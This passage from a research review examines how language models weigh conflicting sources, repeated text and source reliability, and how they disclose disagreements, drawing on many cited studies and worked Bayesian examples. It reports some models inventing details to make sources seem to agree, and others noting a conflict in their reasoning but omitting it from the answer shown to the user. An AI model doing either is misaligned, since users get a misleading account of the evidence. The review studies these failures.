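Removing the fixed total changed little, but removing the weights restored most of the movement, so the loss seems to come from having to assign weights at all. Without weights, however, the five estimates were much closer together and nearly identical. This was an exploratory test on two older models, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

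The experiment doesn't test a stated distribution over answers, because all five estimates concern the same statement and don't divide probability among rival answers. It also never puts the supporting and opposing sentences in the same prompt, so it doesn't present a conflict between sources.

The data also show only the direction of a correct update. If a statement starts at 60%, nobody has established whether the supporting sentence should raise it to 65% or to 90%. A 12-point change could be better or worse than a 20-point one, and some of the extreme answers may have been justified. Asking for five estimates makes models more cautious, in that their numbers are less extreme, but these items can't show whether it makes them better calibrated.

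The two wordings do test how models respond to a weaker source. When the models gave a single estimate, presenting the new sentence as hearsay made that estimate move 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations. Sometimes hearsay moved the estimate in the opposite direction. In one scene, two college football players are in a game, and the opposing sentence claims that all the players are ten years old. Given this as a fact, one Gemma 4 model lowered its probability for the statement from 80% to 0%. When "someone said" it, the same model raised the probability to 100%, apparently because it rejected the claim as incompatible with college football.

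The five estimates also have a spread, which a reader could in principle use to judge how firm a probability is. For GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates moved closer together after a sentence presented as fact, and were 6% to 11% further apart when the same sentence was presented as hearsay. But the difference in spread between fact and hearsay was less than one percentage point, Jhang looked for it only after seeing the main results, and Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern.

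## Whether models side with the majority of sources

Language models often give a claim extra weight because it appears several times in the prompt, even when every copy comes from the same source. It is still unclear whether asking for a distribution corrects this, because none of the five studies in this section compared an answer-only prompt with a distribution prompt on the same conflicting sources. Three measured which answer a model favored, one asked for a probability, and one asked for an answer plus a yes/no flag for skipping the question.

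### When the majority deserves to win

Siding with the majority is often correct. In the dam example, suppose that 1968 and 1971 are equally likely beforehand, and that the three sources are independent and each right 70% of the time. If the true year is 1968, the chance that both blogs give 1968 and the registry gives 1971 is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If the true year is 1971, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the majority's answer of 1968 is correct is 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 0.70.

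The result changes if the second blog copied the first. The two blogs then count as one report for 1968 against the registry's one report for 1971, and each year has a probability of 0.5. The result also changes if the sources differ in quality. In the earlier version, where the blogs are 60% reliable and the registry is 90% reliable, 1971 has a probability of 0.80 although only one source gives it.

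Odds make the calculation shorter. When there are two candidate answers, an independent source that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of its answer by

r / (1 − r)

This factor is 1.5 for a 60% blog and 9 for the 90% registry. Two blogs contribute 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the odds are 9 to 2.25, or four to one, in favor of 1971. The registry would still outweigh five such blogs (1.5⁵ is about 7.6), but six would outweigh the registry (1.5⁶ is about 11.4). Counting sources is therefore a safe rule only when they are independent and about equally reliable.

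Asking for a distribution changes the model's choice only if it changes which year ranks first. Suppose an answer-only prompt produces 1968 even though the registry is far more reliable than the blogs. A distribution with 0.55 on 1968 and 0.40 on 1971 expresses more doubt, but its top answer is still 1968. The more strongly the model favored 1968 to begin with, the further its confidence would have to fall before the choice changed.

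A model could also produce a distribution just by counting sources. It would then put two thirds on 1968 whenever two of the three documents give that year. That is close to the correct 0.70 for three equally reliable sources, but too high if one blog copied the other or the registry is much more reliable. This model would look well calibrated on a test with only equally reliable, independent sources.

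Asking GPT-4.1 for a distribution barely changed its accuracy on multiple-choice questions without documents, so there is little reason to expect the prompt change alone to improve its choices. The result might differ when documents conflict, because they supply the rival answer that the model would otherwise have to generate.

### Repeated text and real agreement

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that an early study of conflicting evidence, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2023), found that models tend to follow the majority. This can happen because more sources agree, because the same claim appears more often in the prompt, or both. Schuster and colleagues set out to separate the two effects.

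They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each question concerned an invented person, building, event or similar entity, so the models could not have learned the answer in training. The prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to pick one of two lettered answers without reasoning first. The researchers read the token probabilities of the letters and did not ask for a stated probability. They defined a model's preference for a source as the change that naming the sources makes:

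preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 with no sources and 0.65 when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other answer, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

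The researchers then gave the social media side an advantage in numbers, in three different ways.

| Evidence against one government table | Average shift in preference | Side the models then favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two social media users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table, credited to both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |

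The shift was more than five times as large when the claim appeared in two users' separate tables as when it appeared in one table with both names on it. A model that weighed sources would treat these prompts alike, because two users support the claim in both. Repeating one user's table, which adds no evidence, moved the models almost as much as adding a second user's table. Most of these models' apparent deference to the majority is therefore a response to repeated text.

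The experiment shows that the models' choice depended on layout. It can't show whether they should trust two users over one agency, because nobody knows how reliable these invented sources are. In the dam example, a model influenced by layout might side with the registry if one page named both blogs as the source for 1968, and with the blogs if each had its own page.

The models received an instruction to identify which sources support each option and judge the sources' credibility. It included the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction strengthened the original source preferences and worked better against plain repetition than against two separate users, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking of sources.

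Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. They used newspapers and private individuals as sources in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

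The way a search tool divides its results into records, the separate items in the list a model reads, can change how much weight the model gives them. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, varied how many records held the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a disputed question. They measured the model's support for that side as the likelihood it gave a prepared answer favoring that side, divided by the combined likelihood of that answer and an opposing one.

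The table shows the change in support, in percentage points, for four small open models. The web evidence comes from real pages on disputed questions. The product evidence is about invented products and is either one advertising campaign rewritten in four styles or four independent tests.

| Model | One web source split into four records | Four web sources merged into one record | One campaign split into four records | Four product tests merged into one record |
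|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +25.2 | −24.7 | +18.5 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +24.4 | −31.6 | +9.7 | −5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +10.3 | −10.1 | +27.4 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +25.2 | −26.7 | −4.4 | −3.0 |

With the web evidence, all four models gave a single source more weight when it filled four records and gave four sources less weight when they shared one record, even though the content of the evidence stayed the same. In a search system that works this way, a long blog post cut into four passages could outweigh a short registry entry.

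Part of this effect comes from the extra headings and separators that four records need. In a control test, Liu and colleagues used six slots in every prompt, kept the total length the same and changed only whether the 160 words filled one slot or four. Support still moved in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons, but by only 0.6 to 13.3 points. The product tests used the same control, but the direction varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, merging the four product tests lowered support by 41.4 points with the documents in one order and raised it by 49.9 in the reverse order, so the average of +4.3 combines two large, opposite effects. These models evidently don't follow a simple rule such as counting the records.

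Repeating a record also shifted the share of yes or no answers by 15.6 to 20.6 percentage points when Liu and colleagues had three models write an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Neither study asked models to state probabilities, so it is unclear how much repetition would distort a written distribution.

### Recognizing the better source and acting on it

A model that follows two blogs over a registry may lack the information that the registry is the better source, or it may have that information and not use it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models for each possibility separately, using 500 invented scenarios.

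In one set of questions, two sources made opposing claims. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The model identified the source with the better record in one request and chose between the claims in a separate request. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else the same and counted how many choices changed. They did not treat either choice as correct. But if nothing else favors one claim, Bayes' rule gives the better source's claim a probability of 7/8, so swapping the records should reverse every choice and produce an effect of 100 points.

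| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

A model's description of its sources doesn't reliably predict how it will weigh them. All six models could identify the source with the better record, but some hardly used that information. Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models expressed a significantly stronger preference than they had shown when answering questions, and in 38 they reversed their preference.

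The scenarios also tested whether models treat copies as separate evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed 2.0% of choices, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed 5.7%. When the second speaker reported an independent observation instead, the change was 58.7 points. For GPT-5.4, the difference between a shared and an independent observation was 75.0 points. Copies had little effect on these models but a large effect on the 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?*. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly newer models, and their scenarios described where each report came from. Real search results seldom include this information, so a model may not be able to tell that one blog copied another.

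Zhang and colleagues then tried to make models use the source records more by adding one of four texts to the original scenario. The first was irrelevant material of similar length, and the second restated the relevant facts in prose. The third, an "evidence ledger", listed the same facts by source and showed which reports shared an origin. The fourth combined the ledger with a general rule for weighting evidence. The table gives the effect, in points, of swapping the records.

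| Model | Original | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made both larger models respond more to the source records. Arranging the facts in a ledger added little, but the rule added 39.2 points for one model and 47.2 for the other. The smallest model still did not respond to the records, although the rule raised its response to whether reports had independent origins from 36.2 points with the ledger alone to 58.2.

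The ledger and rule are an alternative to asking for probabilities. A distribution prompt requires a number for each answer but doesn't explain what should raise or lower it. The rule provides guidance on weighing the evidence without requiring numbers. A prompt could combine the two, and the rule might then help more with choosing the right answer while the distribution might help more with stating how sure to be, but no experiment described here tests that combination.

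The results measure how strongly models respond to a source's record, not how often they are right. When the scenario included a trusted record that settled the question, the three models were right every time with or without the added text. Any comparison of prompts also needs a control for length, because the irrelevant text alone cut the effect of document order from 41.8 to 16.0 points for Qwen3.5-27B. A distribution prompt is longer than an answer-only prompt, so some of its effect on choices could come from the extra text.

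### Stated probabilities and the exact answer

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked models for a probability and compared it with the correct one. Each question has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and the prompt gives the prior probability that it is 1. Two sources supply three reports each, and each report taken alone is right 65% of the time.

The researchers varied how much the reports from one source depend on each other. Each source has its own reading of the state, which may be wrong, and gives three reports that repeat this reading, each with its own occasional random error. All three reports share any mistake in the reading. At a dependence of 0, they are as informative as three independent reports. At a dependence of 1, they are identical, so the second and third add no information. In between, each further report adds some information, but less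 than an independent report would.

In one of their example prompts, the prior is 0.50 and the dependence is 0.3. One source reports 1 three times, and the other reports 1 twice and 0 once. An independent report with 65% reliability multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports at this level of dependence, and a source that splits two to one is worth exactly one. Together they are worth 2.70 reports, so the correct probability is:

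1.86^2.70 / (1 + 1.86^2.70) = 0.84

A model that treated all six reports as independent would subtract the one report of 0 from the five reports of 1 and give a probability of 0.92 based on the remaining four. A model that used only the earliest report from each source would count two reports and give 0.78. The evidence here supports a probability between these two.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such questions to four commercial models. The prompts disclosed the reliabilities, the level of dependence and the source of every report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could reason before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but two questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement within a source. It counted three identical reports as about 2.9 reports when they should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna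 ignored the reports and repeated the prior in about half of its answers.

The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest original report from each source and count it once. The table shows how this changed the average squared distance from the correct probability. A minus sign means the answers improved.

| Model | Independent reports (dependence 0) | Identical reports (dependence 1) |
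|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 | −0.003 |

The instruction did the most harm to the two models that followed it perfectly. They had already been giving the correct probability, and the instruction made them discard four of six useful reports. An average squared distance of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21, such as stating 0.63 instead of 0.84. If each model had picked the state it gave the higher probability, the instruction would also have raised both models' expected error rates by 7.1 percentage points when the reports were independent.

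Haiku followed the instruction almost as closely, and it benefited when the reports were identical because it had been giving them too much weight. Luna improved with independent reports even though it almost never followed the instruction. Following it would have given an answer different from the prior on 415 questions, and Luna gave that answer on only one. But the instruction made Luna repeat the prior less often, which happened to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. Its small improvement with identical reports could be chance.

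A gentler note told the models that copies add no information, that different reports from one source may add some, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. It didn't noticeably harm any of the four models, but it didn't help much either. Telling a model to discount repeated sources is therefore useful mainly if it overcounts them, which has to be tested for each model.

These questions mainly test how much a model should trust the majority, rather than whether it should side with it. In this design, when the prior is even, the state that most of the six reports support is always more likely. Overcounting can lead to a wrong choice only when the prior favors the other state. Every report is equally reliable, so the experiment has no equivalent of the dam's registry.

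All the prompts asked for the probability that the state is 1, which determines the whole distribution because there are only two states. No prompt asked for an answer without a probability, so the study can't show whether asking for one made the models weigh the reports better. It does show that leading models can turn conflicting reports into nearly exact probabilities when the prompt specifies how reliable and how dependent the reports are.

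Documents found by a search rarely include such figures. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of giving numbers. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer on 319 of 998 questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 435. Both had matched the exact answer on all 998 when they had the numbers. Some loss was unavoidable, since the exact answer depends on those numbers.

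Models may also give much less accurate probabilities when they are told not to show their reasoning. In another exploratory run with that instruction, Haiku's average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of its answers that matched the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. This run took place at a different time from the main one, which might explain some of the change.

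### When most of the sources share a bias

In the artificial world of the six reports, errors are random. Real sources often err in the same direction, so a majority can be systematically wrong. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) presents a test with errors of this kind, based on the records a personal assistant might keep about its user. The five sources are a long-term profile, a planner, daily self-reports, a log of payments and appointments, and data from a wearable device. A program generates 30 days of an invented person's life, then derives each source from them with its own distortions. For example, plans are too optimistic and profiles go out of date. Because the program generates the underlying events first, the correct answers to the 18 types of question are known.

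One question was what share of a person's meals were home-cooked. The true figure was 52 of 92, or 57%, so the correct option was "40 to 69%". Only the profile supported it. The planner, the self-reports and the payment log all supported "70% or more", and the device had no data on meals, so a majority vote gave the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 chose the correct option when given only the five sources, but switched to the wrong one when the prompt also described how each source tends to be biased. The researchers picked this case partly because leading models answered it incorrectly, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

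| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the sources | about 69% |
| Best language model, prompted only | 70.0% |
| Best single source for each type of question | 77.3% |
| Best trained method for combining sources | 80.3% |

Voting did worse than relying on one well-chosen source, because sources with a shared bias outvoted an accurate one. The best prompted model was only about as accurate as the vote. This doesn't prove it followed the majority, since two methods can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. The published comparison reports accuracy but not how often each model chose the majority answer.

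The language models did not state a distribution here. They gave one answer and a yes/no flag for whether they would rather skip the question. The trained method did produce a distribution, but a program calculated it by Bayes' rule from the answer that each source supported:

P(answer | reports) ∝ P(answer) × Π P(report from source s | answer)

The program learned these probabilities from 216 invented people whose true answers it was given. Suppose the planner reports "70% or more" for 90% of the people whose true share is in that range, and for 80% of those whose true share is "40 to 69%". A report of "70% or more" then multiplies the odds of the higher option by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Three sources with this bias would together multiply the odds by 1.42, which one reasonably accurate source could outweigh, whereas a majority vote would count them as three full votes.

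To check whether GPT-5.4 had simply misread the sources, Yang and colleagues gave it the same short list of source answers that the trained method used. GPT-5.4 was right 71.4% of the time and the trained method 80.3%, so most of the gap came from weighing the sources rather than reading them. The comparison favors the trained method because it had learned from people whose correct answers were known, while GPT-5.4 had seen no such examples. Adding a few solved examples to GPT-5.4's usual prompt raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in one run. Describing each source's bias in words raised it by only 1.1 points. A distribution prompt gives a model no examples of how its sources err, so it would not solve the problem of weighing them.

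## Whether models notice and report that sources disagree

A model that gives the wrong year for the dam can still help its user by adding that the registry disagrees with the blogs. Models often leave this out, even when they can identify the conflict on request. They mention more conflicts when given a short instruction to point them out. None of the studies in this section tested whether asking for a distribution has the same effect.

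### How researchers score recognition

The simplest test is to ask the model whether there is a conflict. Asking prompts the model to look for one, so a good result doesn't show that it would mention the conflict in an ordinary answer. The result also depends on how the prompt is written. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 short texts, some with an altered fact, and asked whether each text conflicted with what it had learned in training. The model found 14% of the conflicts when asked plainly and 64% when it reasoned step by step. It hardly ever reported a conflict that wasn't there.

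Other researchers check whether an ordinary answer mentions both sides. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo puts an event on October 28 and a website notice moves it to October 29. An answer that gives only October 28 scores 0. An answer that reports both dates and their sources scores 1, even if it doesn't work out which date is right.

A summary can mention every source and still rely mostly on one, so *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* measures how evenly a summary uses its sources. A small model calculates how likely the summary's text is given different combinations of sources, which shows how much each source contributed. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized documents about different things that share a name, the first document accounted for 69% of the total contribution. The measure agreed only moderately with human judges, about as well as the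 judges agreed with each other.

### Mentioning a conflict with and without an instruction

Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, tested how much models' reporting of conflicts depends on being told to report them. They collected 269 questions on which real passages from Wikipedia and medical abstracts support incompatible answers. For example, the answers to how much warming greenhouse gases have caused include 0.45°C and 0.8°C. Eight models answered each question from its passages, once with a plain prompt and once with an added instruction to point out any conflicts. Another language model counted how many of the conflicting pairs of answers each response presented as conflicting.

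| Model | Conflicts reported, plain prompt | Conflicts reported, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 79.7% |
| o3 | 67.8% | 84.4% |

The instruction led all eight models to report more conflicts, and most of the conflicts they reported were real (77% to 87%, depending on the model). It helped less on questions where only some of the answers conflicted. The average for those questions rose from 46% to 53%, a change within the margin of error. The instruction also slightly lowered the quality of answers to questions without any conflict, by up to 5.5 points.

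A person also read 160 responses to the plain prompt and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty responses, the model gave one answer and left out the others. In 17%, it merged the answers into something vaguer, for example by averaging two numbers. A reply that the dam opened "around 1970" would hide the conflict in the same way. In another 13%, the model invented information that made the sources appear to agree.

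These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also fail to mention conflicts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models multiple-choice questions that the models had repeatedly answered correctly, this time adding a text that supported a wrong answer. The prompt asked the models to justify their choice in two to four sentences and didn't mention conflicts. Only about a third of the justifications pointed out the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, noted it more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who doesn't see the reasoning would sometimes miss the conflict. Claude Sonnet 5 noted it more often in the justification.

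In a further test, the models had to use a false document in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A conflict between a document and the model's own knowledge may be harder to spot than a contradiction between two supplied documents.

Models also recognize conflicts between instructions more often than they mention them. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received two incompatible personas to adopt. They acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether they could satisfy both, but in 22% when carrying out an ordinary task.

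### How ConflictScore works

Checking only whether a long answer mentions both sides can miss conflicts, since the answer may disclose one and omit five others. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares every claim in an answer with every document. A language model splits the answer into claims, then reads each claim next to one document at a time and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

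From these labels, a program calculates two scores:

ConflictScore-Count = claims in conflict / all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = average over all claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower is better for both. A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, so that an answer can lower its scores by describing the disagreement. In the dam example, the labels should come out as follows:

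| Claim | Two blogs | Registry | In conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam opened in 1968. | Support | Contradicts | Yes | 0.33 |
| The dam opened in 1971. | Contradict | Supports | Yes | 0.67 |
| Two blogs give 1968, but the registry gives 1971. | Support | Supports | No | 0 |
| The dam opened in 1975. | Contradict | Contradicts | No | 1 |

The answer that describes the disagreement gets the best scores. The more reliable source supports 1971, but 1971 has a worse ratio than 1968 because the ratio counts every document equally and so favors the majority. The count has a different weakness, since it treats 1975 as free of conflict even though no source supports that answer.

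To check the labels, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 90% of the claims in conflict and 98% of the others. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well overall. A person reviewed 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the datasets' own labels. Models are thus good at recognizing a conflict when a program gives them one claim and one document at a time. But the procedure is slow, taking almost ten seconds per claim with Claude Haiku.

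### Scores for written reports

Liu and colleagues had three models write three-paragraph reports on 100 subjects from documents that disagreed. A plain prompt didn't mention conflict. A "balanced" prompt asked the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a longer one gave detailed rules, including one to attribute information to its source.

| Share of claims in conflict | Plain prompt | Balanced | Detailed rules |
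|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were in conflict whatever the prompt. The way conflicts are scored may explain why this seems to contradict the large gains that Nachshoni and colleagues found. The sentence "Two blogs give 1968, but the registry gives 1971" is not in conflict as a whole. But if the model that splits the answer turns it into "Two blogs give 1968" and "The registry gives 1971", each half can count as a conflict. An answer that attributes every statement to its source may therefore score as badly as one that hides the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the detailed rules didn't help. The count of conflicting pairs doesn't have this problem and is better evidence on whether an instruction improves disclosure.

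The two scores together also show that the reports mostly repeated what the majority of their documents supported. For GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain prompt, the ratio was 0.146. Dividing this by 0.513 shows that less than 30% of the relevant documents contradicted a typical claim in conflict.

### Telling a model about the conflict in its answer

Liu and colleagues also tested whether showing a model a detected conflict helps it correct its answer. The models answered two-option TruthfulQA questions, which cover common misconceptions, using ten documents from a web search. If the procedure found a conflict, the researchers showed the model its first answer and the conflicting evidence and asked it to reconsider. In a comparison condition, they told the model to watch for contradictions but gave it only one attempt.

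| Accuracy | Plain prompt | Told to watch for conflicts | Conflict fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Feedback helped all four models, Gemini the most. Among Gemini's 221 answers with a detected conflict, 50 were wrong at first. Feedback corrected 37 of these and made 5 of the 171 correct answers wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, feedback corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and made 8 of 207 correct answers wrong.

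Compared with the prompt to watch for conflicts, the gains were only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Some of the gains may come from the second attempt, or from the advice in the feedback prompt to put accuracy above agreement with the majority. That advice didn't always work. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer after feedback because several authoritative-looking documents claimed that chewing gum was itself illegal.

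The test measured whether the final choice was right, and not whether the model told the user about the conflict.

### What an even split leaves out

A probability distribution alone doesn't show whether sources disagree. A model may give 1968 and 1971 a probability of 0.5 each because its sources conflict, but it can give the same numbers with no documents at all. A user who sees only the numbers may wrongly conclude that the sources disagree.

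If two independent registries, each right 90% of the time, give different years for a reservoir, their evidence is equally strong and each year gets a probability of 0.5. The same split can also come from an ambiguous question, if the model is unsure whether the user means the year the reservoir began to fill or the year it officially opened.

Each case calls for a different next step, but the distribution alone doesn't show which one. If two registries disagree, the user should find out why, and if there are no documents, the user should look for some. If the question is ambiguous, only the user can clarify it.

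Sources can also disagree when one answer is much more probable than the other. Suppose a registry that is right 99% of the time gives 1971 and a blog that is right 60% of the time gives 1968. The odds are 66 to 1 in favor of 1971, a probability of about 0.985. A system that reported conflicts only when the probabilities were close would not report this disagreement.

### The same probability with different evidence behind it

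Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, study what a probability omits by using a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, an observer who has seen k heads in n tosses should give the next toss this probability of heads:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

| Evidence so far | Probability of heads | After one more head |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.50 | 0.67 |
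| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The three probabilities are the same until new evidence arrives. Li and colleagues call the current probability the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave models some evidence about the coin, added new tosses, usually sixteen, and compared how strongly the old and the new evidence affected the estimate:

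weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old evidence / effect of new evidence)

When a perfect reasoner has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, the old tosses have four times the effect of the new ones, so the weight of the old evidence is 16 × 4 = 64.

The experiment tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models received the 64 tosses either as a full record (heads, tails, tails and so on) or as a summary of the counts, which contains the same information about the coin's bias. They then estimated either the number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the chance of heads on the next one. The table gives the weight for five models; for a perfect reasoner, it would be 64 in every cell.

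| Model | Next hundred: record | Next hundred: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weight depended heavily on how the prompt presented the evidence and what it asked, and the largest models' weights were no closer to 64 than the smallest models'. Even when the record and the summary led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, the two estimates moved apart after the same sixteen new tosses in five of the six models compared this way. In four of them, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record.

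Li and colleagues conclude that these models work out from the text each time how much evidence lies behind an estimate, rather than keeping track of it. In support of this, when three of the models reasoned before answering and wrote down the counts, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a record or a summary. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

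The coin experiment has no conflicting documents, and its result applies only partly to the dam. More tosses give a more precise estimate of a coin's bias, whereas the dam has a single opening year. If the reliability of each source is known, one more independent blog that is right 60% of the time raises the probability of 1971 from 0.50 to 0.60, whether the even split came from two registries or from no documents. The evidence behind the split matters more when the sources' reliability is uncertain, as it usually is, because two registries that contradict each other are also a reason to trust registries less.

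### One answer for each source

A model could avoid this ambiguity by listing each answer with the sources that support it, such as "1968 (two blogs); 1971 (public registry)". Wang and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in their 2023 study, arguing that a model should present the conflicting answers and let the user choose. They compared a supplied text with the model's own memory, and a disagreement between those two sources doesn't show which is right. They asked the model for one answer from each source, but not for the evidence behind it or its probability.

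GPT-3.5 gave both answers correctly only 3% of the time with the plain request, because it usually gave just one. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 47%, and a more detailed prompt, which told the model to disregard one source while answering from the other, raised it to 57%. GPT-4 scored 6% with the plain request and 66% with its best prompt. So even the best model in 2023 needed careful prompting to answer in this format.

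Later studies tested conflicts between supplied texts. *WikiContradict* (2024) collected 253 cases based on contradictions that Wikipedia editors had identified, and found that models often handled them poorly. *Who's Who* (2024) found that models did better on questions with more conflicting answers, which suggests that they are more likely to miss a conflict when there are only a few such answers. The dam example, with two candidate years, would be one of the harder cases. Nachshoni and colleagues then scored individual pairs of answers, but their instruction also did not specify a reply format.

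### Requiring the model to fill in a conflict field

A prompt can go further and require every reply to include a field describing any conflict between sources. In the closest experiment among these studies, from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), the model names the type of conflict either before it answers or in the same reply. Given definitions and examples of each type, GPT-4o named the right one 59% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 61%. A required field may therefore often describe the conflict wrongly, which could mislead the user and make the model's own answer less accurate.

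*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system whose replies note conflicts, list the sources used and state a confidence level. It adds these only after a separate step has detected a conflict, so they can't help with conflicts that this step misses. The paper acknowledges that its main score for handling conflicts favors systems with a component for detecting them.

Neither of these prompts asks for a probability for every answer. The NOVA training described earlier comes closer because it combined a single confidence score with a judgment on whether the passages agree, but the study didn't measure whether users learned of the conflict. The experiment with evidence ledgers measured only which claim the model chose. These studies don't show whether a conflict field and a distribution work better together than either does alone.

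## Whether asking for probabilities makes models decline to answer

There is little evidence that asking models for a confidence score makes them decline more questions themselves, though a program can act on the score. In the most direct comparison with an answer-only prompt, most of Claude's extra abstention came from a rule that discarded its low-scoring answers. Telling the models to say "I don't know" when unsure worked about as well or better, without a score. None of the six studies in this section asked a model to state a distribution.

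### When an answer is worth giving

The earlier scoring example, with one point for a right answer and none for declining, extends to any penalty. If a wrong answer costs c points, an answer that is right with probability p earns this many points on average:

p − c(1 − p)

That is more than zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

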